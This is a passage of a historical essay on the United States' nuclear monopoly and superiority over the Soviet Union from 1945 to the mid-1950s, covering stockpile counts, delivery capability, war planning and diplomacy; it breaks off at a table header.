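# Monopoly and Lasting Superiority in Nuclear Arms, and What They Imply for Leads in AI

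## Four ways to measure a lead in nuclear arms

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, dropped two more on Japan that August, and was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Through the 1950s and most of the 1960s, the United States still had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, and far more aircraft and missiles that could carry them between continents. Historians still argue over how much this advantage mattered, partly because "lead" can refer to who had the weapon first, who could use it in a war, who had more of it, or who could still strike back after an attack. The word is ambiguous in the same way in current arguments about the American lead over China in artificial intelligence.

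### Weapons, carriers and terms

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium. The two bombs in the American stockpile at the end of 1945 each yielded about 20 kilotons, the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. A thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bomb uses an atomic explosion to make light nuclei fuse, and it can be hundreds of times as powerful. The warhead on the American Titan II missile yielded nine megatons, or nine million tons of TNT.

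A long-range bomber can carry bombs to a target more than 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 kilometres) away and return. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a rocket that carries a warhead between 3,000 and 8,000 nautical miles. A submarine-launched missile is fired from a vessel that can hide at sea. The distances are those used in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, a year-by-year count by Norris, Arkin and Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

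Bombers and missiles are *delivery vehicles*, and a *strategic warhead* is one carried by a bomber or missile that can reach the rival's homeland. The *stockpile* is every nuclear warhead a state holds, and it is much larger than the number of strategic warheads. Norris's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) lists American nuclear artillery shells, land mines, depth charges, torpedoes, anti-aircraft missiles and a bazooka-like launcher that soldiers could fire from a jeep. Most of these could not have reached Soviet territory from American soil.

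*First possession* is the date when a state first has a working example of a technology, such as a tested bomb. A *monopoly* lasts as long as no other state has one. *Deployable capability* is what a state could use in war on a given date, which depends on carriers, crews, bases and knowledge of the targets as well as on warheads. It can come years after first possession. Norris and colleagues count 473 American strategic bombers at the end of 1948, but they note that the Air Force had fitted only about 60 of them to carry an atomic bomb.

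*Superiority* is a large advantage in deployable weapons over a rival that also has some, and *parity* is rough equality. Which term applies can depend on whether one compares launchers, warheads, or the ability to retaliate. At the end of 1969, the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,053, but the United States still had 2.6 times as many strategic warheads.

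The remaining term is *assured retaliation*, the ability to suffer a first strike and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. A state can have assured retaliation without matching the attacker in anything.

### The counts and how far to trust them

| Year | US stockpile (declassified) | Soviet stockpile (estimate) | US strategic warheads (estimate) | Soviet strategic warheads (estimate) | US delivery vehicles | Soviet delivery vehicles (estimate) |
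|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 | 0 | 447 | 0 |
| 1956 | 3,692 | 430 | 2,123 | 84 | 1,470 | 22 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,600 | 3,127 | 354 | 1,559 | 138 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,300 | 3,267 | 481 | 1,653 | 235 |
| 1969 | 27,552 | 11,000 | 4,736 | 1,815 | 2,109 | 1,431 |
| 1972 | 26,516 | 14,000 | 7,601 | 2,573 | 2,167 | 2,207 |
| 1978 | 24,418 | 25,000 | 10,832 | 5,516 | 2,086 | 2,557 |

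Only the American stockpile column uses official totals. The figures up to 1961 come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and the later ones from a Pentagon fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The Pentagon's count covers active and inactive warheads but not retired ones waiting for dismantlement. By that count, the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967.

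No comparable Soviet release exists. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) wrote that Russia had disclosed very little about the size of its stockpile, and that they worked from officials' statements and American assessments. The Soviet stockpile column follows the yearly series in Norris and Kristensen's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, rounded to two significant figures because the estimates don't support more precision.

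The columns for strategic warheads and delivery vehicles come from Norris and colleagues. They assumed that the United States had 200 bombs at the end of 1949, but the government later released the true total of 170, which the table uses instead. Their American warhead counts for later years are also partly guesswork, because nobody outside the war-planning staff knew how many bombs each aircraft would carry. They assume two per B-52 bomber up to 1959 and an average of 3.3 in 1960, when a more versatile bomb entered service. This change in the assumed load accounts for much of the rise in American strategic warheads that year.

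Revisions based on better documents suggest how far off the Soviet estimates could be. In *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, Norris and Cochran (1997) raised their estimate of the 1956 Soviet bomber force from 22 aircraft to 40, and of its bombs from 84 to 120. For 1978, their new warhead total differed from the old one by a single warhead. The early Soviet figures could therefore be off by a large percentage, but even by the higher count, the United States had almost 18 times as many strategic warheads in 1956. No plausible error would put the Soviet Union ahead in the 1950s. In 1972, however, the estimated Soviet lead in delivery vehicles was 40 out of more than 2,000, so a modest error could shift the date the Soviet Union overtook the United States on that measure by a year or so.

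Differences in definition cause bigger discrepancies than secrecy does. For 1962, Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in the *Historical Statistics of the United States*, gives 7,211 American strategic warheads, while Norris and colleagues give 3,267. Gartner includes every bomb held for the bomber force, not just those the aircraft would have carried. Either count is defensible, but an author who takes the American figure from one source and the Soviet figure from the other can more than double the American lead without noticing.

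### How long the lead lasted

Superiority requires a rival with some weapons, so the broad counts start in 1949, when the first Soviet test ended the US monopoly. *Russia Nuclear Overview*, by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, dates the test to 29 August.

| Measure | American lead begins | Soviet Union draws level or ahead | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tested bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
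| ICBM launchers in service | 1959 | end of 1969 | 10 years |
| Submarine-launched missiles in service | 1960 | 1974 | 14 years |
| All intercontinental delivery vehicles | 1949 | 1972 | 23 years |
| Total stockpile | 1949 | about 1978 | 29 years |
| Strategic warheads | 1949 | not by 1987 | more than 38 years |

The American lead in the same rivalry lasted four years or nearly four decades, depending on the measure. The lead in strategic warheads lasted so long mostly because the United States began in the 1970s to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile. Its strategic warheads rose from 6,064 at the end of 1971 to 10,832 seven years later, while its delivery vehicles did not increase. The Soviet Union began doing the same a few years after the United States did. At the end of 1987, the last year of the count, it had an estimated 10,442 strategic warheads to the American 13,002.

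The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) over its full range in August 1957, more than a year before the United States did. This was a lead only in first possession, because the United States put ICBMs into service sooner. Its first Atlas went on alert on 31 October 1959, while Norris and colleagues find no Soviet ICBM in service until 1960, when they count four. The Soviet Union also put ballistic missiles on submarines first, in 1958, two years before the American Polaris. By the end of 1960, the United States had 32 submarine-launched missiles and the Soviet Union had an estimated 30.

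One can also measure a lead by how long the follower takes to reach a number the leader has already passed. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) put the American lead in number of weapons during the buildup at six to ten years. The lag in strategic warheads was longer for a time. The Soviet Union reached the 1956 American total in 1970, fourteen years later.

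Norris argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles, so American superiority "could never be sustained or taken advantage of". If superiority means numbers, it is too strong to say that it could never be sustained, because by some counts the United States kept its lead for decades. The counts alone don't show whether it could take advantage of that lead.

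### Why a ratio can mislead

The usual measure of superiority is a ratio. By that measure, the American lead in strategic warheads fell from about 25 to 1 in 1956 to 7 to 1 in 1962 and 2 to 1 in 1978. Measured as a difference, the lead grew from 2,039 warheads in 1956 to 2,786 in 1962 and 5,316 in 1978, after peaking at nearly 7,000 in 1976. Both calculations are correct, but neither measures how many Soviet warheads would hit American cities if an American first strike went mostly to plan.

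Measuring explosive power gives yet another result. The American stockpile grew from 18,638 warheads in 1960 to 22,229 in 1961, while its total yield fell by almost half, from 20,491 megatons to 10,948. According to the National Academy of Sciences, total Soviet megatonnage was considerably higher than American megatonnage in the later Cold War.

For a first strike the number that matters is how many of the victim's weapons survive. If the victim has *N* weapons and the attacker destroys a share *p* of them, the survivors number

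*N*(1 − *p*).

Suppose the attacker destroys 95% of the defender's weapons. A defender with 40 weapons then has 2 left, and a defender with 1,000 has 50 left. The attacker's own total does not enter this calculation. A country with 2,000 weapons attacking one with 40 has a 50 to 1 advantage, as does a country with 50,000 attacking one with 1,000, but the second attacker must expect 25 times as many weapons in reply.

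The formula also gives the success rate an attack needs. To leave no more than two survivors, an attacker must destroy 95% of a force of 40 but 99.8% of a force of 1,000. A disarming strike therefore becomes much harder as the smaller arsenal grows, even if the larger arsenal grows in proportion.

A bigger arsenal raises *p* by letting the attacker send several warheads at each target, but only if the attacker can find the targets. If one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a missile silo, and hits and misses are independent, two warheads raise the chance to 96% and three to just over 99%. Extra warheads don't help against a submarine that the attacker can't locate. If the attacker knows where only 38 of 40 weapons are, the other two will survive an attack of any size, except by luck.

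So *p* depends heavily on how the victim keeps its forces. Norris and Cochran report that during the Cold War the United States kept about two-thirds of its strategic forces on alert, including roughly 60% of its missile submarines. The Soviet Union kept more than 80% of its ICBMs ready to fire within minutes, but it did not keep its bombers on alert and had only 15 to 20% of its missile submarines at sea, because it expected enough warning to disperse the rest. Two countries with equal numbers of launchers could thus expect quite different numbers to survive a surprise attack. A small force can even have more surviving weapons than a large one. For example, if an attacker destroys a quarter of 40 well-hidden weapons, 30 survive, but if it destroys 95% of 500 exposed weapons, only 25 survive.

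The formula gives an average, but a government considering a first strike also has to worry about worse outcomes. Surviving launchers also need working communications and a way through the enemy's defences, so *N*(1 − *p*) is an upper limit on expected retaliation. Still, unlike the ratios, the formula shows how many launchers would survive. At the same 95%, about 12 of the estimated Soviet launchers in the table would survive in 1962 and about 72 in 1969. Whether a dozen would have been enough to deter an American president depends on what that president would have found unacceptable, which the formula doesn't measure.

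## The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Until August 1949 the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons to use in response to an American attack. In the formula *N*(1 − *p*), *N* was zero, so on paper the American advantage was as large as it would ever be. The only limits on it were in the American armed forces, which had few bombs, few people who could assemble one and few aircraft that could carry one, and knew little about their potential targets.

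### Bombs in pieces

The American stockpile held two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. These figures count nuclear cores, the pieces of plutonium or enriched uranium that explode, and the early figures are approximate. According to *The Formative Years*, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's official history of the Pentagon's first years, nobody submitted an official inventory before the spring of 1947. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the bombs from the Army in January 1947. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, later recalled that only one of them had been "probably operable".

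Cores were the scarce part in mid-1947, with only 13 for 29 sets of casings, explosives and electronics. Many of the scientists and technicians who had built the wartime bombs had gone home, and when the Commission took over, only one of the three plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, was in full operation. The military had also exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the summer of 1946 to test their effects on ships. That September President Truman cancelled a third test after General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, told him how few bombs were left.

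Almost all the bombs were copies of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Each weighed about 10,000 pounds (4,500 kilograms), and technicians built it by hand. Shaped blocks of high explosive, called lenses, surrounded the core, and when they all went off at the same instant, the blast squeezed the core until a chain reaction began. A finished bomb could not be stored for long, because the batteries that powered its fuses ran down within a couple of days and heat from the plutonium damaged the explosive if the core stayed inside too long. The Commission therefore stored the cores separately, and a team had to put each bomb together shortly before use. Assembly was slow because the firing circuits were intricate and the glue holding the lenses in place took a long time to dry. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947-1997*, the official history of the military's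 nuclear organisation, a trained team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble a bomb.

For a while no such team existed. The civilian scientists who had assembled the Bikini bombs left after the tests, and for the next six to eight months, by the agency's account, the United States could not have assembled a bomb. Colonel Gilbert Dorland, who was training Army engineers to take over the work at Sandia Base in New Mexico, later recalled, "We were plain bluffing." At the time he was a little more hopeful, and by the end of 1946 he believed the unit had some competence. When several explosive lenses stuck together during training, the trainees tried to dissolve the glue with gasoline. An expert from the Los Alamos laboratory ordered everyone out of the building because a slight knock could have set off the mixture.

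In June 1947 the engineers still had not held a joint exercise with the bomber crews. The Army had planned for three assembly teams. If each team took two days per bomb and worked without a break, the three teams would have needed about five weeks to assemble the 50 bombs in the US stockpile in mid-1948.

On 3 April 1947, Lilienthal briefed Truman on the state of the stockpile. There were about a dozen cores, apparently not all usable, and too few people to assemble them into bombs. Lilienthal thought the number came as "quite a shock". Another person at the meeting, quoted in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), remembered that the president "looked grim and gray". Yet Truman had heard a similarly low number from Eisenhower seven months earlier and had thought it enough to win a war. The shock in April may have come from learning that the bombs weren't ready for use. Truman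 then confirmed an earlier order to keep producing bombs at the existing rate.

American Diplomacy also reports an estimate that the United States needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. In December 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set a goal of 400 bombs by January 1953. They worked out that number from the uranium ore they expected to receive and the capacity of the plants, so it is better evidence of what the United States could make than of what it would have needed.

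In April and May 1948, the United States tested new bomb designs in the Pacific. The designs made mass production possible, and the largest explosion yielded 49 kilotons, more than twice the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. The stockpile more than tripled between mid-1948 and the end of 1949, but the United States had 50 bombs or fewer for about three of the four years of its monopoly.

### Aircraft, bases and maps

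Ordinary B-29s, the four-engined bombers of the Pacific war, could not carry an atomic bomb, so the Air Force modified some under the code name Silverplate. Lee notes in *From Superfortress to Poseidon* that the nuclear version had fewer guns, in exchange for range and carrying capacity. There were 46 of these aircraft during the war and 23 at the end of 1946. Early in 1948 there were about 32, all in one unit at Roswell, New Mexico. Norris and colleagues give a total of about 60 for the end of that year.

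The modified B-29s could not attack the Soviet Union from the continental United States. In a war, the president would first have had to order the Commission to release the bombs, because the law left them in civilian custody. The Air Force would then have flown bombs and assembly teams to an overseas base, most likely in Britain, where the teams would have assembled each bomb and hoisted it from a pit into the aircraft. A newer bomber, the B-36, could attack from the United States by way of Alaska, but it had persistent engine trouble.

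The United States relied on British bases, which gave Britain a say in any attack. Britain also had a veto until January 1948, more than halfway through the monopoly. Under a secret agreement made at Quebec in 1943, neither country could use atomic bombs against anyone else without the other's consent. James Forrestal, who became the first Secretary of Defense in 1947, seems to have learned the agreement's full contents only that year, and wanted to denounce it at once. Negotiators replaced it the following January.

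The war plan for the year to mid-1949, code-named TROJAN, listed 70 Soviet cities as targets. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), a secret study for the Joint Chiefs, reported that planners knew only 30 of them well enough to attack. Reconnaissance crews would have had to survey the other 40 after the war began. Planners also had too little confirmed information about Soviet atomic plants to assign any bombs to them, so even the preventive war that some Americans wanted might not have preserved the monopoly.

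Secrecy within the American government made planning harder. The committee that estimated how far the Soviet army could advance had not been told when or on what scale the United States might use atomic weapons. It therefore left the weapons out of its estimate and warned that they would probably make a difference.

In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, tested the Air Force's long-range bomber crews with a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio. They were to bomb at night, from high altitude, using radar. The crews received photographs of Dayton from 1938, about as old as the pictures they would have had of many Soviet cities. Some aircraft turned back with mechanical trouble, and most of those that reached the city missed their aiming points by one to two miles. LeMay later wrote that not one aircraft had finished the mission as briefed. A Nagasaki-type bomb that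 missed by two miles would have left many factories standing. In a real attack, the crews would also have been under fire.

### What the Harmon committee found

Forrestal had asked in October 1948 what the planned attack would do to the Soviet war effort. Harmon and colleagues, two officers each from the Air Force, Army and Navy, answered on 12 May 1949. The plan assigned 133 bombs to the 70 cities. Crews would attack the 30 most important cities in the first two weeks and the rest by the end of the first month, using up most of the stockpile.

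The committee's findings are an estimate of what would happen if everything worked. The committee had to assume that every bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs had left the chances of delivery to a separate study. It also assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point, though the crews at Dayton had been far less accurate.

On that basis, the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the 70 cities and injure another four million. It would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently. The worst damage would be to the oil industry. The committee saw at least a 70% chance of severe damage to three-quarters of refining capacity and to all production of high-octane aviation fuel. Electricity generation would be almost undamaged, and unskilled workers could soon repair the railway lines.

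The committee also calculated what would happen if only some of the bombs reached their targets. The deaths in the last row are slightly above 2.7 million because the committee rounded its figures.

| Share of bombs delivered | Deaths | Other casualties | Urban area under enough blast to destroy weaker buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 750,000 | 1,000,000 | 165 square miles |
| 50% | 1,500,000 | 2,000,000 | 325 square miles |
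| 75% | 2,250,000 | 3,000,000 | 490 square miles |
| 100% | 3,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 650 square miles |

The committee concluded that even a completely successful bombing campaign would not by itself "bring about capitulation". It expected most Soviet citizens to see the bombing as proof of what their government had told them about foreigners, and to fight harder. Soviet forces' ability to advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East "would not be seriously impaired", although shortages of fuel and equipment would weaken them later. American intelligence expected the heaviest Soviet ground fighting in roughly the first three months, and much of Western Europe might have fallen by the end of that period. The bomb would have helped the United States in a long war, but it could not have protected American allies from invasion at the start.

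The officers still called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet ability to make war, and called the advantages of using it early "transcending". The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the conclusions in July. They added that the oil industry would lose much more than the average industry, and that the findings about morale were informed opinion on a matter nobody could settle.

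The figures for deaths and industry are rough. The committee got 20 to 30% when it estimated industrial damage from the area of cities destroyed, and reached the higher range by combining this with studies of particular industries. It also assumed that fires would cover about the same area as the blast damage, so the death toll could be too low. The finding about capitulation was still plausible, because the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and kept fighting. But those deaths came over four years, and nobody knew how a government would react to losing a tenth as many people in a month.

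American officers continued to disagree publicly about the bomb. In October 1949, a few weeks after news of the Soviet test, Vice Admiral Arthur Radford told Congress that an "atomic blitz" would neither deter a war nor win one. Radford had a stake in the argument because the Secretary of Defense had recently cancelled the Navy's new aircraft carrier while the Air Force kept its B-36s. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that the country could not afford an army as large as the Soviet one, so its greatest strength was the threat of quick retaliation.

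### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet programme

*Deterrence* uses a threat to stop a rival from doing something, while *compellence* uses one to make a rival act or undo something it has done. The United States tried to gain politically from its monopoly in both ways. It first tried in negotiations, and most of the people involved did not know how few bombs there were. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, only Eisenhower and the Secretary of War regularly received the stockpile figures in 1946, and Secretary of State James Byrnes did not.

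Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes was carrying one in his pocket. The ministers went home without an agreement.

In early 1946 a group under Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the Undersecretary of State, proposed an international authority to control every stage of atomic weapons production. They thought a simple ban policed by inspectors would fail. Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan. Baruch thought the proposal too weak on enforcement, so he added penalties for countries that broke the rules and barred any country from using its veto in the United Nations Security Council to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs in steps, as other countries accepted these controls.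 Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, about two weeks before the first bomb test at Bikini.

The Soviet government rejected Baruch's plan and proposed that all countries first give up atomic weapons, with no inspection and the veto intact. The two sides disagreed mainly over who would take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop work on a bomb while the United States still had some. Even after destroying its bombs, the United States would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs with no way to check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued publicly that the United States should commit to a definite schedule for destroying its bombs instead of deciding the timing itself. Truman dismissed Wallace soon afterwards.

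A gentler American proposal might not have succeeded either. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and almost ten months before Baruch spoke, Joseph Stalin had set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, the commissar for internal affairs, to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. Stalin gave it priority for scientists, materials and prison labour, even though the country was still recovering from the war. The threat implied by the American monopoly hadn't deterred him from seeking a bomb, and it was probably a large part of why he wanted one so quickly.

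Stalin played down the bomb in public. In September 1946 he told a British journalist, Alexander Werth, that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war, because there were not enough of them. This was partly a bluff, given what he was spending on his own bomb, but he had grounds for it. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency notes that Stalin knew from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, and perhaps from other spies, that the American stockpile was small. In that sense he understood American strength in 1946 better than Byrnes did. His claim that the bomb could not decide a war was also close to what American officers told the Joint Chiefs in secret three years later.

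### The Berlin blockade

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Stalin wanted to stop the Western powers from creating a separate West German state, or else to push them out of the city. The Western governments began to supply the sectors' roughly two million people by air.

In July Truman agreed to send about 60 B-29s to Britain. Newspapers described them as atomic bombers, and American officials did not correct them, but none of the planes had the Silverplate modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. The bombs remained in the United States, as did the unit that could drop them, which was based in New Mexico.

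Truman's other decisions that summer also kept the bomb in the background. On 21 July Forrestal asked him to move the stockpile from the Commission to the armed forces, arguing that the existing arrangement could cause confusion and delay after a surprise attack. The budget director, James Webb, warned that a transfer then could look like secret preparation for war. Truman refused the request and, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. In May he had asked the Joint Chiefs for a war plan without atomic weapons, but by the end of July Forrestal had told the Chiefs to give priority to the atomic plan. In September Truman told advisers that he prayed he would never have to order the bomb's use, but that he would do so if necessary.

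The blockade lasted ten more months after the B-29s arrived. Stalin lifted it on 12 May 1949, after the airlift had carried the city through the winter and a Western embargo had hurt the economy of the Soviet zone. Sending the bombers failed as compellence, or at most helped a little. It is harder to say whether it worked as deterrence. Soviet aircraft harassed the transports, but Soviet forces did not try to stop the airlift by shooting them down, which could have started a war. Stalin may have held back because of the bomb, but he may also have wanted to avoid any war with the United States so soon after the Second World War.

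### Did the bomb restrain Stalin?

Winston Churchill said in March 1949 that without the American bomb the Soviet Union would already have made Europe communist. The main evidence for this view is that Stalin had a much larger army in Europe than the Western powers did, but never used it against them. When he blockaded Berlin, he chose a form of pressure that he could call off at any time, and he left the air routes open. The bomb also made the United States more willing to take risks. Forrestal wrote in December 1947 that, along with industrial and naval strength, it let the country "assume certain risks otherwise unacceptable" while spending money on restoring world trade. American forces had shrunk enormously since 1945, and it is hard to imagine Washington being so relaxed about the Soviet army without the bomb.

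Deterrence explains the peace only if Stalin would otherwise have attacked, but historians have found little evidence in Soviet archives that he planned to invade Western Europe in those years. Even if the atomic bomb had never existed, he would have had reason enough for caution, because his country was exhausted and he had just seen American industry supply much of the Allied war effort.

Stalin's conduct during the monopoly gives some support to the view that the bomb changed little. He tightened Soviet control over Poland and Hungary, backed the communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded Berlin four months later. He also turned down the Baruch Plan and gave up little in negotiations over Germany. Truman later claimed to have forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Stalin might have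 gone further if the United States had not had the bomb, but these events show that it could not use its monopoly to reverse what he had already done.

David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) draws on Soviet sources, takes a position between these two. He argues that the bomb probably made Stalin more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, since concessions would have looked like weakness. This fits the record better than either of the simpler views because it explains both why Soviet pressure on Berlin stopped short of shooting and why Molotov was so stubborn in London when only the United States had the bomb. But the claim about caution rests mostly on things Stalin did not do, and few records exist of him explaining his reasons.

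## The Soviet bomb and the American response, 1949 to 1955

On 24 August 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) repeated its forecast that the first Soviet atomic bomb would most probably appear in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one five days later. The test ended the American monopoly, but the Soviet Union had no bombers able to attack the United States and fly home until about 1956. Meanwhile, the United States built weapons much faster than the Soviet Union did. By 1955 the American lead in weapons that could be used in a war was far larger than it had been during the monopoly.

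### The Soviet route to the test

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who ran the Soviet project, chose to follow the American route, and the first Soviet bomb closely resembled the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs had passed on a detailed description of that bomb in 1945. Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues that he was using stolen information, so, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he suggested promising ideas at meetings and seminars, which the physicists researched for themselves. This was slower than handing over the documents, but it left the Soviet Union with scientists who understood the weapon and could improve it.

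The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies saved the Soviet project about two years. If so, the American monopoly would have lasted six years instead of four without them. But the spies could not supply uranium, and the Soviet Union had very little high-grade ore. It took ore from Czechoslovakia and East Germany and, as The New York Review of Books recounts, used prisoners to mine new deposits in Central Asia. Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that even with Fuchs's help, the test came 20 months after the target date the Soviet government had set in 1946. If the delay came mainly from obtaining ore and building factories, which seems likely, better information about the bomb's design would not have shortened it much.

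The CIA's analysts knew about the shortage of ore and gave it too much weight. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. Steury (*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, 2005) points out that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate as the analysts did more work. British intelligence, whose forecast also relied on the supposed lack of uranium, expected a bomb by January 1951.

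Better evidence had been available since early 1947, when a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Pure calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody could have needed so much of it for anything else. The CIA calculated that the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Its analysts discounted this because it did not fit their figures for Soviet ore reserves, which came from pre-war geological surveys. They did not know that the Soviet Union was already mining uranium in the Urals.

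In June 1947 the analysts also calculated a worst case. They assumed that the Soviet Union had a small working reactor and would now progress as fast as the United States had during the war. This gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb, four months after the actual test. The worst case was a much better forecast than the later date they considered most probable, but they kept repeating the later date.

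An American weather aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test over the North Pacific on 3 September, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. The National Security Archive, an American institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that a fuller detection system using seismic and acoustic instruments was not yet in place. The United States could therefore have gone on believing it had a monopoly for some time after losing it.

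### From one bomb to a force

The Soviet Union had used up its only bomb in the test. According to Holloway, it did not have enough plutonium for a second until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December. Norris and Kristensen estimate that it had about five bombs in 1950 and 25 in 1951.

The Soviet Union's main bomber was the Tu-4, a copy of American B-29s that had made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944. With a bomb on board, the Tu-4 could fly about 5,000 kilometres in total. That was enough to attack Western Europe or Japan and return, but not the mainland United States. According to a CIA memorandum of August 1950, cited in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988), the Soviet Union might strike the United States by sending bombers on one-way missions or by smuggling bombs into American harbours on merchant ships.

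In a test in October 1951, a Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb for the first time. From about then, the Soviet Union could probably have bombed cities in Western Europe and the British airfields that American bombers would have used. It could also have tried a few one-way attacks on the United States, losing every aircraft and crew it sent.

The first jet meant to do better was the M-4, which entered service in 1955, but its range was too short for a return flight. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union after Stalin, recalled that the designer had suggested landing in Mexico after bombing the United States, and that he had dismissed the idea. The Tu-95, a propeller-driven bomber that could make the round trip, reached its first units in 1956. Norris and Cochran begin their yearly count of Soviet intercontinental bombers at the end of that year, with an estimated 40 aircraft. The Soviet Union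 took four years to match the American bomb and, by that count, another seven to threaten the United States with more than a few desperate attacks.

The Soviet Union caught up faster with the hydrogen bomb, though how much faster depends on what counts as one. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded Mike, an experimental device with a yield of about ten megatons. It was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller device in which layers of fusion fuel strengthened an atomic explosion. It yielded about 400 kilotons and was light enough for a bomber to carry. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes American shock that the test came only nine months after Mike.

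But the Soviet design of 1953 could not easily produce explosions of many megatons. Mike used a separate atomic bomb to compress and ignite the fusion fuel, and the Soviet Union first tested a bomb of that kind in November 1955. It was therefore nine months behind the United States in first having any bomb that used fusion, and three years behind in having the more powerful design. By 1955 the United States had tested a 15-megaton device, more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

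### The American build-up

Truman's advisers argued over whether to build the hydrogen bomb in the autumn of 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme. They weren't sure the bomb would work, and they feared a weapon with no natural limit to its power. The bomb's supporters answered that the Soviet Union had already surprised the United States once and might be ahead on this weapon. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue.

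Fuchs had signed a confession in London four days earlier. He had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, so it was reasonable to assume that Soviet scientists knew what he had heard. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), it is unclear how much the case affected Truman's first order, but it clearly influenced a second one. The secrets were worth less than people feared, because the design the Americans had discussed in 1946 did not work, and they did not find one that did until 1951.

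When Truman approved the hydrogen bomb, he also ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the team that wrote it between February and April 1950. The White House had no powerful national security adviser at the time, and *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, argues that he in effect did that job. In the resulting paper, NSC 68, the team warned that in four or five years Soviet forces would be strong enough for a surprise atomic strike on American territory. The team expected the Soviet Union to have 200 bombs by mid-1954. The later estimate for that year is 150, so the forecast was not far off, but the Soviet Union still had no good way to deliver its bombs to American cities.

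Worried by the Soviet test, Nitze's team wanted a rapid build-up of all the armed forces. This looked unaffordable in April 1950 and became possible only after the Korean War began in June. The American defence budget then tripled in three years.

*In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) lists three decisions to expand the production of bomb material. Truman ordered the first in the autumn of 1949 and the second in October 1950. The third, in January 1952, was to raise plutonium output by another 50% and enriched uranium output by 150%. The government built large new plants in South Carolina, Kentucky and Ohio. By 1952 several new types of bomb were replacing the hand-built ones of the monopoly years. Some were ten times as powerful, and others were small enough for fighter aircraft to carry.

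| Year | US stockpile (declassified) | Soviet stockpile (estimate) | Approximate difference | Approximate ratio |
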